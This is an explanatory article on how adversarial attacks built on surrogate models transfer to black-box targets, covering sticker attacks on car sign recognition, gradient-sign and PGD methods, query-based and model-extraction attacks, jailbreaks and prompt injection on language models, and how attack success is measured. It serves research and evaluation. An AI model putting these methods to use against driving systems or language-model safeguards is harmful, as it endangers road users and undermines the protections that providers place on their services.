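# Transfer of adversarial attacks from surrogate models to black-box driving systems and language models

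## Surrogates, targets and adversarial inputs

Machine-learning models can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. It may be a picture of a stop sign that a classifier labels as a yield sign, or a request worded so that a chatbot answers what its developer trained it to refuse. The most direct way to find such an input is to use the model's internals to compute which changes are most likely to cause such an output. Companies that sell driving software or access to a language model often keep those internals secret, so an outsider cannot run this computation on the product, but can run it on another model that does the same job and then try the resulting input on the product. Sometimes the attack works there too, which researchers call transfer.

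Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used published attack methods and publicly available detectors to compute sticker patterns designed to make a detector overlook a sign. They then tested the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs against four vehicle models from the best-selling US brands. The manufacturers do not publish their sign-recognition software, and Wang and colleagues knew of no general way to reverse-engineer it. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public detector and vehicle, 28 had no effect on the car, but an attack could succeed every time against a particular car's sign function.

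In this case the public detector is the surrogate model, the one the attacker can inspect and use to build the attack. The detector inside the car is the target model. The sticker is an adversarial patch, a printable pattern placed in a scene to mislead a vision model. Wang and colleagues mostly studied hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there, for example with a poster that covers a whole sign face.

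### How an attacker computes the change

A model's loss measures how far its output is from the correct answer. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to reduce the loss. The gradient guides this adjustment by giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes a little. An attacker instead leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels of the input, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

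This requires access to the model's weights and gradients, known as white-box access. An attacker without it has only black-box access. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) also includes grey-box cases, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

The attacker must also limit how much the input changes, because replacing a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a dog would not reveal a flaw in the model. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to any single pixel. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), for instance, lets each value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only part of the scene and has to keep working after printing and from different distances, at different angles and in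 different lighting.

With a per-pixel budget, the attacker's problem on the surrogate is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $f_s$ the surrogate, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change. The notation $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any one pixel. This is an untargeted attack, for which any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong output, and so minimises the loss measured against that output instead.

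Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a solution that takes a single step:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x),y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The surrogate multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1 and adds the results to get a score of 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.3. A positive score means "stop sign", which is the correct answer. The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient at each pixel has the opposite sign to that pixel's weight: minus, plus, minus. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker darkens the first pixel, brightens the second and darkens the third. The new image is 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and its score is 1.0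 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the surrogate no longer classifies it as a stop sign. Because the score is a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would lower it more.

The score moved by 0.6, which is the budget (0.1) times the average size of a weight (2) times the number of pixels (3). The number of pixels matters a great deal, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, because many changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so with weights of the same average size, changing each pixel by about 0.0004 would shift the score just as far.

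An attacker who sees only the surrogate cannot know whether the altered toy image will also fool the target. If the target has the weights 1, −2 and 1, it gives the original image a score of 0.1 and the altered one −0.3, so the attack transfers. If the weights are 1, 2 and −1, the score rises from 1.1 to 1.3, and the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

The one-step formula is an approximation for deep networks, which are not simple weighted sums, but it is often good enough. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. With a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, they also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photo classifier, gave to a photograph. A common refinement, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small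 steps instead of one and pulls the image back inside the budget after each.

### Ways to attack a model without seeing inside it

A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's internals, but the term does not specify what else the attacker can do, such as query the target. The most restricted case is the zero-query attack, in which the attacker builds the attack without querying the target. Awad and colleagues study this case, giving the attacker full access to one or more surrogates but no queries to the target until the adversarial examples are finished. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of camera-based driving systems, makes the same assumption and counts any disruption of normal driving as a success.

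In a query attack, the attacker instead learns from the target's responses by repeatedly submitting an input, looking at the response and changing the input. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change, without a surrogate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) showed that attacks can also work when the attacker has a limited number of queries, sees only some of the scores, or sees only the final label. It presented targeted adversarial examples for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Queries can cost money and leave a trail that the provider can notice. Querying a car is also slow, because the attacker has to show it another sign each time.

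Model extraction also uses queries, but its aim is to learn about the model itself. NIST classes it as a privacy attack because it leaks information about the developer's model. An attacker can train a surrogate on the target's answers and then use it to mount a transfer attack. The final step is the same as in a zero-query attack, but the success rate is weak evidence of what an attacker without query access could do. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists transferability, query-based optimisation and surrogate models as separate resources for black-box attacks, though many attacks combine them.

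In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes examples during training so that the finished model has a flaw. Transfer and query attacks change only the inputs to the finished model.

### The discovery of transfer

People were looking for ways to fool classifiers well before deep learning. NIST traces the earliest known work to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had shown adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it, which reverses the setup of the later gradient-sign method. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

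They expected such minimal changes to be accidents of one particular training run. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and gave one network the adversarial examples made for another. A network trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for a network of the same design trained on the first half. Random noise of about the same strength caused an error rate of 2.4%, so the effect was real but small. When they made the changes roughly two thirds stronger, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally strong noise still caused only 2.7%. Transfer in this first experiment depended heavily on the size of the changes. An attacker who makes the smallest change that fools the surrogate leaves little margin for differences between the surrogate's decision boundaries and the target's.

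A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues sped up the computation of adversarial examples with the one-step method, and found that different kinds of models often give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned similar functions, an explanation that later work has tested and revised.

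These experiments used models that the researchers had trained themselves. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that ran on other companies' servers. They uploaded a set of digit images to MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, which trained a network on them and returned only labels. To attack this network, they began with as few as 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels. They then used the surrogate's gradients to create new images in the directions where its output was changing, had MetaMind label these too, and repeated the cycle.

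After six rounds, the set had grown to 6,400 images. This surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it. The rate rose to 84.24% with a surrogate that started from 150 digits from a standard test set. The same strategy produced misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples, depending on the surrogate, transferred to a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained on their own machine.

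These figures may not apply to products. The MetaMind result used a large perturbation budget, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong digit counted as a success. The researchers had set up the hosted models in their own accounts, without any surrounding system to detect unusual inputs. The attack also relied on the target's labels, so it was not a zero-query attack. Papernot and colleagues did establish that keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it. In the same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the finding beyond neural networks to other kinds of classifier, including decision trees and support vector machines.

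### The model and the system around it

Those experiments ended once the classifier had labeled an image, but in a car the label is an early step in a longer process. A detector draws a box around each object in the camera's stream of images and names it. Some detectors, such as YOLO, do this in one fast pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages and have a reputation for accuracy. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next so that the system can follow each object over time. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. As the car moves, the camera captures the scene from a new position.

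*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) groups the sensing, detection and tracking together as perception, and notes that it may also use radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The end-to-end systems in *AD$^2$* go from sensor input to control output without separate parts for these tasks, so an attack on them directly targets the driving behaviour.

A language-model service also includes software around the model. The company running it usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions along with the user's message. Filters may check the message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also monitor patterns across many requests and suspend an account based on what it finds. Some services let the model read documents or web pages and use software tools. An attacker can then place text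 in that material that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

Attackers of such a service often seek a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Text cannot be changed in small continuous steps as pixels can, so attackers may search for an adversarial suffix, a string of characters to append to the request.

"The target" can mean the model alone or the whole system that contains it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that attacks on driving should be measured at the system level, such as by how often the vehicle collides, because counting the detector's mistakes leaves out the tracker, the planner and the controller. The same attack can succeed against the model and fail against the system. A sticker may hide a stop sign from the detector in most camera images,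 but the car may still stop because the detector found the sign in one of the others. A jailbreak may get a forbidden answer from a language model, but a filter may block it before the user sees it.

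## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that have the effect the attacker wanted. To compute it, they have to decide what counts as that effect, which inputs to test, what the attacker may know about the target, and what to compare the result with. These decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

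### Counting a success

Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate to alter $N$ images and submits them to the target $f_t$. If $x'_i$ is an altered image and $y_i$ its correct label, the ASR of an untargeted attack is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_t(x'_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack the statement becomes $f_t(x'_i)=t_i$, where $t_i$ is the label the attacker chose in advance.

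Targeted attacks, which must produce a label the attacker chose, succeed much less often than untargeted attacks, which only need to produce a wrong label. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 published attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. One attack, block shuffle and rotation, computes its gradients on rearranged copies of the image. The untargeted version, built on the common photo classifier ResNet-50, made another classifier, VGG-16, mislabel 96.8% of the photographs. The targeted version succeeded on 27.2%, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of 10. On ViT, a classifier with a very different design, the rates were 54.3% for the untargeted version and 4.4% for the targeted one.

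The untargeted formula also counts images that the target would have got wrong without any attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks on 5,000 photographs that four standard classifiers all labelled correctly, so any error those classifiers made on an altered photograph was a result of the attack. But they also tested defended models, which got some of the original photographs wrong. One of these, an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples), got 77.8% of the originals right, so its error rate without an attack was 22.2%. The ASR of a standard PGD attack on this model was 22.1%, so the attack had no net effect. Another adversarially trained model was about as accurate on the originals (77.0%) but got 61.2% of the altered photographs wrong. The accuracy on unaltered images is needed to show that the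 attack failed on the first model and worked on the second.

Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting the error rate without an attack, or by testing only on inputs that the target handled correctly before the attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are stricter, keeping only inputs that every system in the comparison gets right. This makes it clear that the attack caused the errors, but it favours easy inputs, so the rate may not hold for the full range of inputs that a deployed model receives.

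Even a large rise in errors does not prove that the attacker found a weakness the two models share, because any change of the same size might have confused the target. A control can rule this out, such as the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues used in the first transfer experiment. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual budget, a change of up to 16 per pixel value, is large enough to degrade an image for many models at once, so their main test allows only 4. They also run targeted attacks with the larger budget, since general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular label. When they combined the small budget with a targeted goal, most attacks had a success rate of nearly 0%, and they consider that test too strict for general use.

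For a language model, a grader also has to judge whether each answer really complies with the forbidden request, and different graders can give different success rates for the same answers.

### What the attacker knows about the target

In most image experiments, the surrogate and target models are trained on the same public dataset, ImageNet, and use the same 1,000 labels. Zhao and colleagues follow this practice and note that researchers rarely study transfer between models trained on different data. Someone attacking a commercial product may not know its training data or its labels.

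Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, estimated how much this shared background helps. They downloaded about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google Search, trained surrogates on some of them, and used the surrogates to attack classifiers trained on ImageNet. With four surrogates, the attack reduced the targets' accuracy by 58% to 61%. With surrogates of the same four designs trained on ImageNet itself, the reduction was 71.9%. The ImageNet surrogates also distinguished 1,000 classes and the others at most 25, so the gap cannot be attributed to shared data alone. Still, an attacker without the target's data was dangerous, though noticeably less effective than the standard test would suggest.

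Jalwana and colleagues then let the attacker query the target and train the surrogates on its outputs. This improved the result by only 5.1% over the version without queries. Queries may help more in other set-ups, such as the attack on MetaMind.

A researcher who runs an attack for various numbers of steps and reports the best result on the target has used information that a zero-query attacker would not have, even if those tests aren't counted as queries. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that use momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, transferred best within 10 steps and could get worse after that, while other attacks needed more steps. They recommend publishing the whole curve of success against the number of steps so that readers can see how much the stopping point matters.

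### Comparing one attack with another

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it transfers better than older ones, but Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the comparisons in earlier work to be fair. A common problem involved attacks that average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image. Using more copies generally improves transfer but requires more computation, and some researchers used many copies for their own method but only one for the older method.

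Comparisons using unequal numbers of copies put diverse inputs (DI), an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, at a disadvantage. In one test, variance tuning (VT), a later method that adds random noise, reached 68.62% with 20 copies, while DI reached 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20. Zhao and colleagues found that DI outperformed all the later attacks of its kind that they tested when each used the same number of copies.

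Three years later, Wang, Ge and colleagues found similar problems in a larger set of attacks. VT averaged 52.7% across their models, while two later attacks by other researchers, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. These averages also need care because they include success on the surrogate. Plain iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD, averages 27.7% in their table but 21.7% without the surrogate.

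Some differences between experiments are easy to miss. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have attacked different models. Some researchers also test images without first rounding the pixel values, but an attacker would normally have to save the image as a file, which rounds the values and, in a format such as JPEG, compresses them. Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in how noticeably they change an image. Zhao and colleagues held all attacks to the same maximum change per pixel, yet almost all the transfer attacks altered the image more noticeably than plain PGD did on five measures of visual similarity.

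### Dividing by the success on the surrogate

The ASR on the target alone does not show how much of an attack's strength was lost on the way. For this, researchers use the transfer rate (TR). If $\text{ASR}_{ij}$ is the success on model $j$ of an attack built on model $i$, then

$$\text{TR}_{ij}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{ij}}{\text{ASR}_{ii}}$$

A TR of 1 means that the attack works as often on the target as on the surrogate. Because TR is a ratio, it can be high even when the attack rarely succeeds on either model. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time on both models has a TR of 1, while one that succeeds 100% of the time on the surrogate and 60% on the target has a TR of 0.6.

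In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the one-step gradient-sign method fooled its own surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16 on 54.6%, which gives a transfer rate (TR) of 1.11. A ten-step version with momentum fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% and VGG-16 on 57.9%, for a TR of 0.58. The momentum attack fooled VGG-16 slightly more often, but its TR is about half as high.

### A transfer matrix for three driving models

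*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) uses the transfer rate as its main measure. It studies three vision-language models (VLMs), Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which take images and text and give a written description of the road scene and a recommended action. The researchers placed adversarial patches on roadside advertising in CARLA, a driving simulator.

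In the crosswalk scenario, the car approaches at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A patch on a bus shelter, visible from about 30 metres, is meant to make the model recommend accelerating or keeping speed when it should recommend braking. In the highway scenario, the car travels at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

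Fernandez and colleagues built one patch per model and scenario without using the model's gradients. They began with random noise, tried small random variations, and moved the patch towards those that brought the model's answer closer to a chosen unsafe answer. This took 150 rounds with 40 candidate patches each, or about 6,000 queries to the source model. They scored each candidate on five slightly altered copies, so the true number would be nearer 30,000 if every copy needed its own query. The search sent no queries to the other two models, which were the targets.

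They then tested every patch on every model, with five simulated drives for each pairing and scenario. They sampled the model's answer every half second, which gave 8 to 12 frames per drive. The resulting transfer matrix for the crosswalk shows the ASR, with the published TR in brackets:

| Patch built on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
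| OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (0.85) | 71.7% |

The diagonal shows each patch's success rate on its own source model. On the other models, the patches succeeded between 58% and 72% of the time, and on the highway between 62% and 74%. Fernandez and colleagues conclude from these results that using a variety of model designs offers little protection.

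A weaker attack on the source model can raise the transfer rate and make the target look more vulnerable. In the Dolphins column, the LeapVAD patch reached 65.2% and the OmniDrive patch 61.7%, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Their transfer rates are much further apart, at 0.91 and 0.73, mainly because the LeapVAD patch was less effective on its own source (71.7% against 84.4%).

One printed TR also departs from the formula. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so its TR should be 1.01. The published value of 0.85 matches 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive. The highway matrix has the same error. Dividing by the target's own figure is a legitimate but different measure, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues call normalised transfer ASR. It shows how close a transferred attack comes to one built directly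 on the target.

Fernandez and colleagues rank the models by the average TR of the patches that come from the other two, and call Dolphins the most vulnerable. The ranking changes with the measure:

| Target | Average incoming ASR | Average incoming TR, as published | Average incoming TR, by the formula | Average incoming ASR divided by the target's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 63.5% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
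| OmniDrive | 65.2% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| LeapVAD | 65.3% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Dolphins is the most vulnerable of the three models by the published TR, but the least vulnerable by ASR. OmniDrive is the most vulnerable when TR is calculated from the formula. ASR is the relevant measure for choosing which model to put in a car, because it gives the chance that an outsider's patch works.

However, the differences in that column are too small to support any ranking. Each average comes from ten drives and roughly 100 frames, so the gap of 1.8 points between Dolphins and LeapVAD amounts to about two frames. Frames half a second apart on the same drive also show nearly the same scene, so the 100 or so frames are weaker evidence than 100 separate tests. Fernandez and colleagues give confidence intervals of 4 to 6 points for their frame-level averages.

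It is also unclear what the matrix measures. Fernandez and colleagues describe its values as scenario-level success rates, but with five drives such a rate could only be a multiple of 20%. Their ASR formula counts frames. They also publish separate frame-level rates that are higher, for example 82.3% instead of 76.0% for the Dolphins patch on Dolphins, and do not explain the difference.

### The missing comparisons

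Fernandez and colleagues ran five drives per model and scenario without a patch to measure how often each model recommends an unsafe action anyway. They do not report the results, which could considerably change the estimate of transfer. If Dolphins and OmniDrive both gave the unsafe answer in 30% of frames without a patch, the Dolphins patch would have added 46 percentage points on Dolphins and 28 on OmniDrive, and the share of its effect that transferred would be 0.62 instead of 0.77.

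They also describe no test with a random or neutral patch, although the random noise that started every search could have served as one. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern and how much came from placing a strange, conspicuous poster at the roadside. A poster that disrupted all three models whatever its pattern would produce high rates across the whole matrix, and these would look like transfer.

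The matrix contains some evidence that the pattern matters. Each model was most vulnerable to the patch built on it, and for OmniDrive the gap was large (84.4% against 58.3% for the Dolphins patch). But for LeapVAD it was only about 3 points (71.7% against 68.5% for the OmniDrive patch). Fernandez and colleagues also optimised a "universal" patch on all three models together, which reached 64.3% on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. These figures do not measure transfer, because the patch was tested only on models used to optimise it. On each model, a patch built on one of the other two did slightly better than the universal patch. The search may have had too few rounds to find a patch that worked well on all three models, or much of the effect may not depend on the details of the pattern. Testing a neutral patch would help to separate these explanations.

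The three models phrase their answers differently, so Fernandez and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, to compare each answer with a target sentence. For the crosswalk, the target was an instruction to accelerate because the road is clear. All the crosswalk patches therefore had the same goal and were scored the same way, which makes the comparison more even. But similarity scores can reflect shared words as well as shared meaning, and an answer that advises braking may share many words with one that advises accelerating. If the scoring confused such answers, it would do so for all three models, and the error would again look like transfer. Fernandez and colleagues report no check of the scores against human readings.

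Finally, the researchers did not print the patches. They imitated real viewing conditions by shifting the patch by up to 5 pixels, varying its brightness by up to 10%, and slightly changing its contrast. They kept colour values between 0 and 255 and treated this as a guarantee that the patch could be printed, but every ordinary digital image meets that condition, and printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. They measured the model's recommendations, which would not necessarily lead to a collision. The study is reasonable evidence that patches built on one of these models are followed by unsafe recommendations from the others in simulation. It does not establish how much of that is transfer, or which model is safest.

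### What a transfer claim has to state

A reader can check a claim that an attack transfers if the researchers state:

- what counts as success, whether the attacker had to cause a chosen output, and who or what judged the result;
- the unit they counted (an image, a video frame, a drive or a conversation) and how many independent trials they ran;
- the exact versions of the surrogate and the target, and any training data or labels the two share;
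- every use of the target before the final test, including to choose settings or to pick the best of several attacks;
- how large a change they allowed, and in what form it reached the target, such as a saved file, a simulated poster or a printed one;
- the target's error rate on the same inputs with no attack, and with a harmless change of the same size in the same place;
- the ASR on both the surrogate and the target, since a reader can compute the TR from these but cannot recover them from the TR;
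- the number of steps, image copies and queries they gave to each attack in a comparison;
- whether they tested a model by itself or the whole system around it.

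## Why an attack made for one model can work on another

Two models trained separately end up with different weights, so it is not obvious why an attack computed on one should mislead the other. Researchers have explained it by similarities in the directions of the models' gradients, by similarities in the positions of their decision boundaries (the borders between inputs that get different labels), and by fragile patterns in the data that both models learned. These explanations are compatible, since learning the same patterns could give two models similar gradients and boundaries.

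### Gradients that point the same way

Suppose an attacker moves an image a short distance $e$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the attacker has a budget for the whole image and no cap on any single pixel. If $g_s$ is the surrogate's gradient at the original image and $\|g_s\|$ its length, the change is

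$$\delta=e\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|}$$

Over a short distance the target's loss is nearly linear, so it rises by about

$$\Delta L_t\approx g_t\cdot\delta=e\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the target would follow $g_t$ itself. The angle would then be zero, the cosine 1 and the rise $e\|g_t\|$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

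In high dimensions, even a small cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is very unlikely to arise by chance. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. The squared cosines between the target's gradient and a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/150,528. Its cosine is typically about 0.0026 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. A cosine of 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, is about 39 times larger. It still gives only a tenth of the white-box effect, so the attacker would have to move about ten times as far to raise the loss by the same amount.

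When the attack has a cap on how much each pixel can change, a similar measure replaces the cosine. It is the share of the target's total absolute gradient at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share at pixels where they have opposite signs. In the earlier three-pixel example, the surrogate's weights were 2, −3 and 1. The target with weights 1, −2 and 1 has the same signs throughout, so the attack had its full white-box effect. The target with weights 1, 2 and −1 matches only on the first pixel, which gives 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. The transferred attack therefore raised that target's score by 0.2, half the 0.4 by which a direct attack would have lowered it.

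Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the cosine formula and used it to identify three factors that affect transfer. The first is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. The second is how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. An attacker who maximizes the surrogate's loss gains little if the peak depends on one particular training sample, because the target is unlikely to have a peak in the same place.

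They tested these factors on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the surrogate each had 5,900 training images, with none in common, and the attacker never queried the target. The models ranged from linear classifiers to neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Each kind had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model simple. For each kind of model they could attack directly, the weakly regularised version had longer gradients and made more errors under a direct attack. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Attacks made on surrogates with a more variable loss transferred less well. A second test, on detectors of Android malware, gave broadly the same results.

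However, gradient length indicates vulnerability only when comparing models of the same kind. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the longest gradients in the digit test but was not the most vulnerable. A black-box attacker also cannot measure alignment, because they lack the target's gradient.

The derivation also assumes that the target's loss stays nearly linear. Transferred attacks sometimes beat direct ones, which the formula rules out because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they used surrogates for data poisoning, and they cite an earlier case with altered inputs. They attribute it to smoother surrogates, which can lead the attacker to a higher peak than the target's own irregular loss would.

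More importantly, the derivation assumes this alignment without explaining why the gradients of two separately trained networks should be closer in direction than two random vectors.

### Decision boundaries that lie close together

An attacker can use any direction steep enough to cause an error, even if it is not the steepest. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many such directions there are. If a direction with cosine $\alpha$ to the gradient is steep enough, there can be up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions with that cosine, again because the squared cosines cannot add up to more than 1. When a tenth of the maximum effect is enough to cause an error, the attacker has as many as 100 such directions. The more directions mislead each model, the more likely it is that some of them mislead both.

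Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions in which an image could be changed to fool the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. A random combination of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions that fooled the source also fooled the target.

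They also measured how far an image has to move to reach each model's decision boundary, where the model changes its answer. In the direction of an attack on an undefended network, the boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. An attack that goes slightly further than it needs to on the surrogate will therefore often cross the target's boundary too, as Szegedy and colleagues' stronger changes did. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of a real digit from another class, so the similarity is not limited to places where the models fail.

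These results involve large changes. Tramèr and colleagues allowed a distance of 5, the same as changing every pixel of a digit by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an image about 4 towards the nearest real digit of another class changed their logistic regression model's answer. An attacker allowed a distance of 5 can change an image about as much as turning it into another digit would. Boundaries that seem close together at this scale might be far apart for an attacker limited to smaller changes.

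Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether transfer is inevitable between any two models that are accurate on a task but vulnerable to direct attacks, and found that for some data it nearly is. To turn 3s into 7s and 7s into 3s, they shifted each image along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. This cut the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, of a quadratic one (which can also use products of pixels) from 99.3% to 51%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. They proved that such a shift fools any accurate model whose internal features roughly preserve the direction between the two averages. The convolutional network, which lost the least accuracy, did not meet that condition.

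They also built a case in which transfer fails. They gave two pixels in the centre of each image opposite signs if the image showed a 3 and the same sign if it showed a 7. A quadratic classifier can use this clue because the product of the two pixels always identifies the digit, but a linear classifier cannot, because neither pixel is informative by itself. Before the alteration, attacks had transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both were still easy to fool, but the gradient-based attack that fooled the linear classifier did not affect the quadratic one, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one.

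These altered digits would not occur in practice, but they provide a counterexample to the claim that vulnerable models always share their vulnerabilities. They also suggest that transfer depends on whether two models rely on the same features of the data.

### Fragile features that both models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed this idea into a general account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Standard training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps predict the label. Some patterns in ordinary photographs predict the label well but are so faint that a small change to the image can reverse them. These patterns are in the data, so two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses a shared pattern for one model will also reverse it for the other.

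They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

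Ilyas and colleagues use the term "non-robust feature" for a feature that is useful but not robust. For example, the outline of an animal's ears would be robust, but a texture too faint for a person to notice might not be.

To test whether such features exist, they trained a new classifier only on images that look mislabelled. They took each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, chose another class, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then gave the altered picture the new label, so a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They tested the new classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

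When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the real pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have done no better than guessing. In a stricter version, all pictures from one class were given the same new class, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled a cat. A classifier that learned the visible content would then call every real dog a cat and score close to zero, but the new classifier scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the stricter version.

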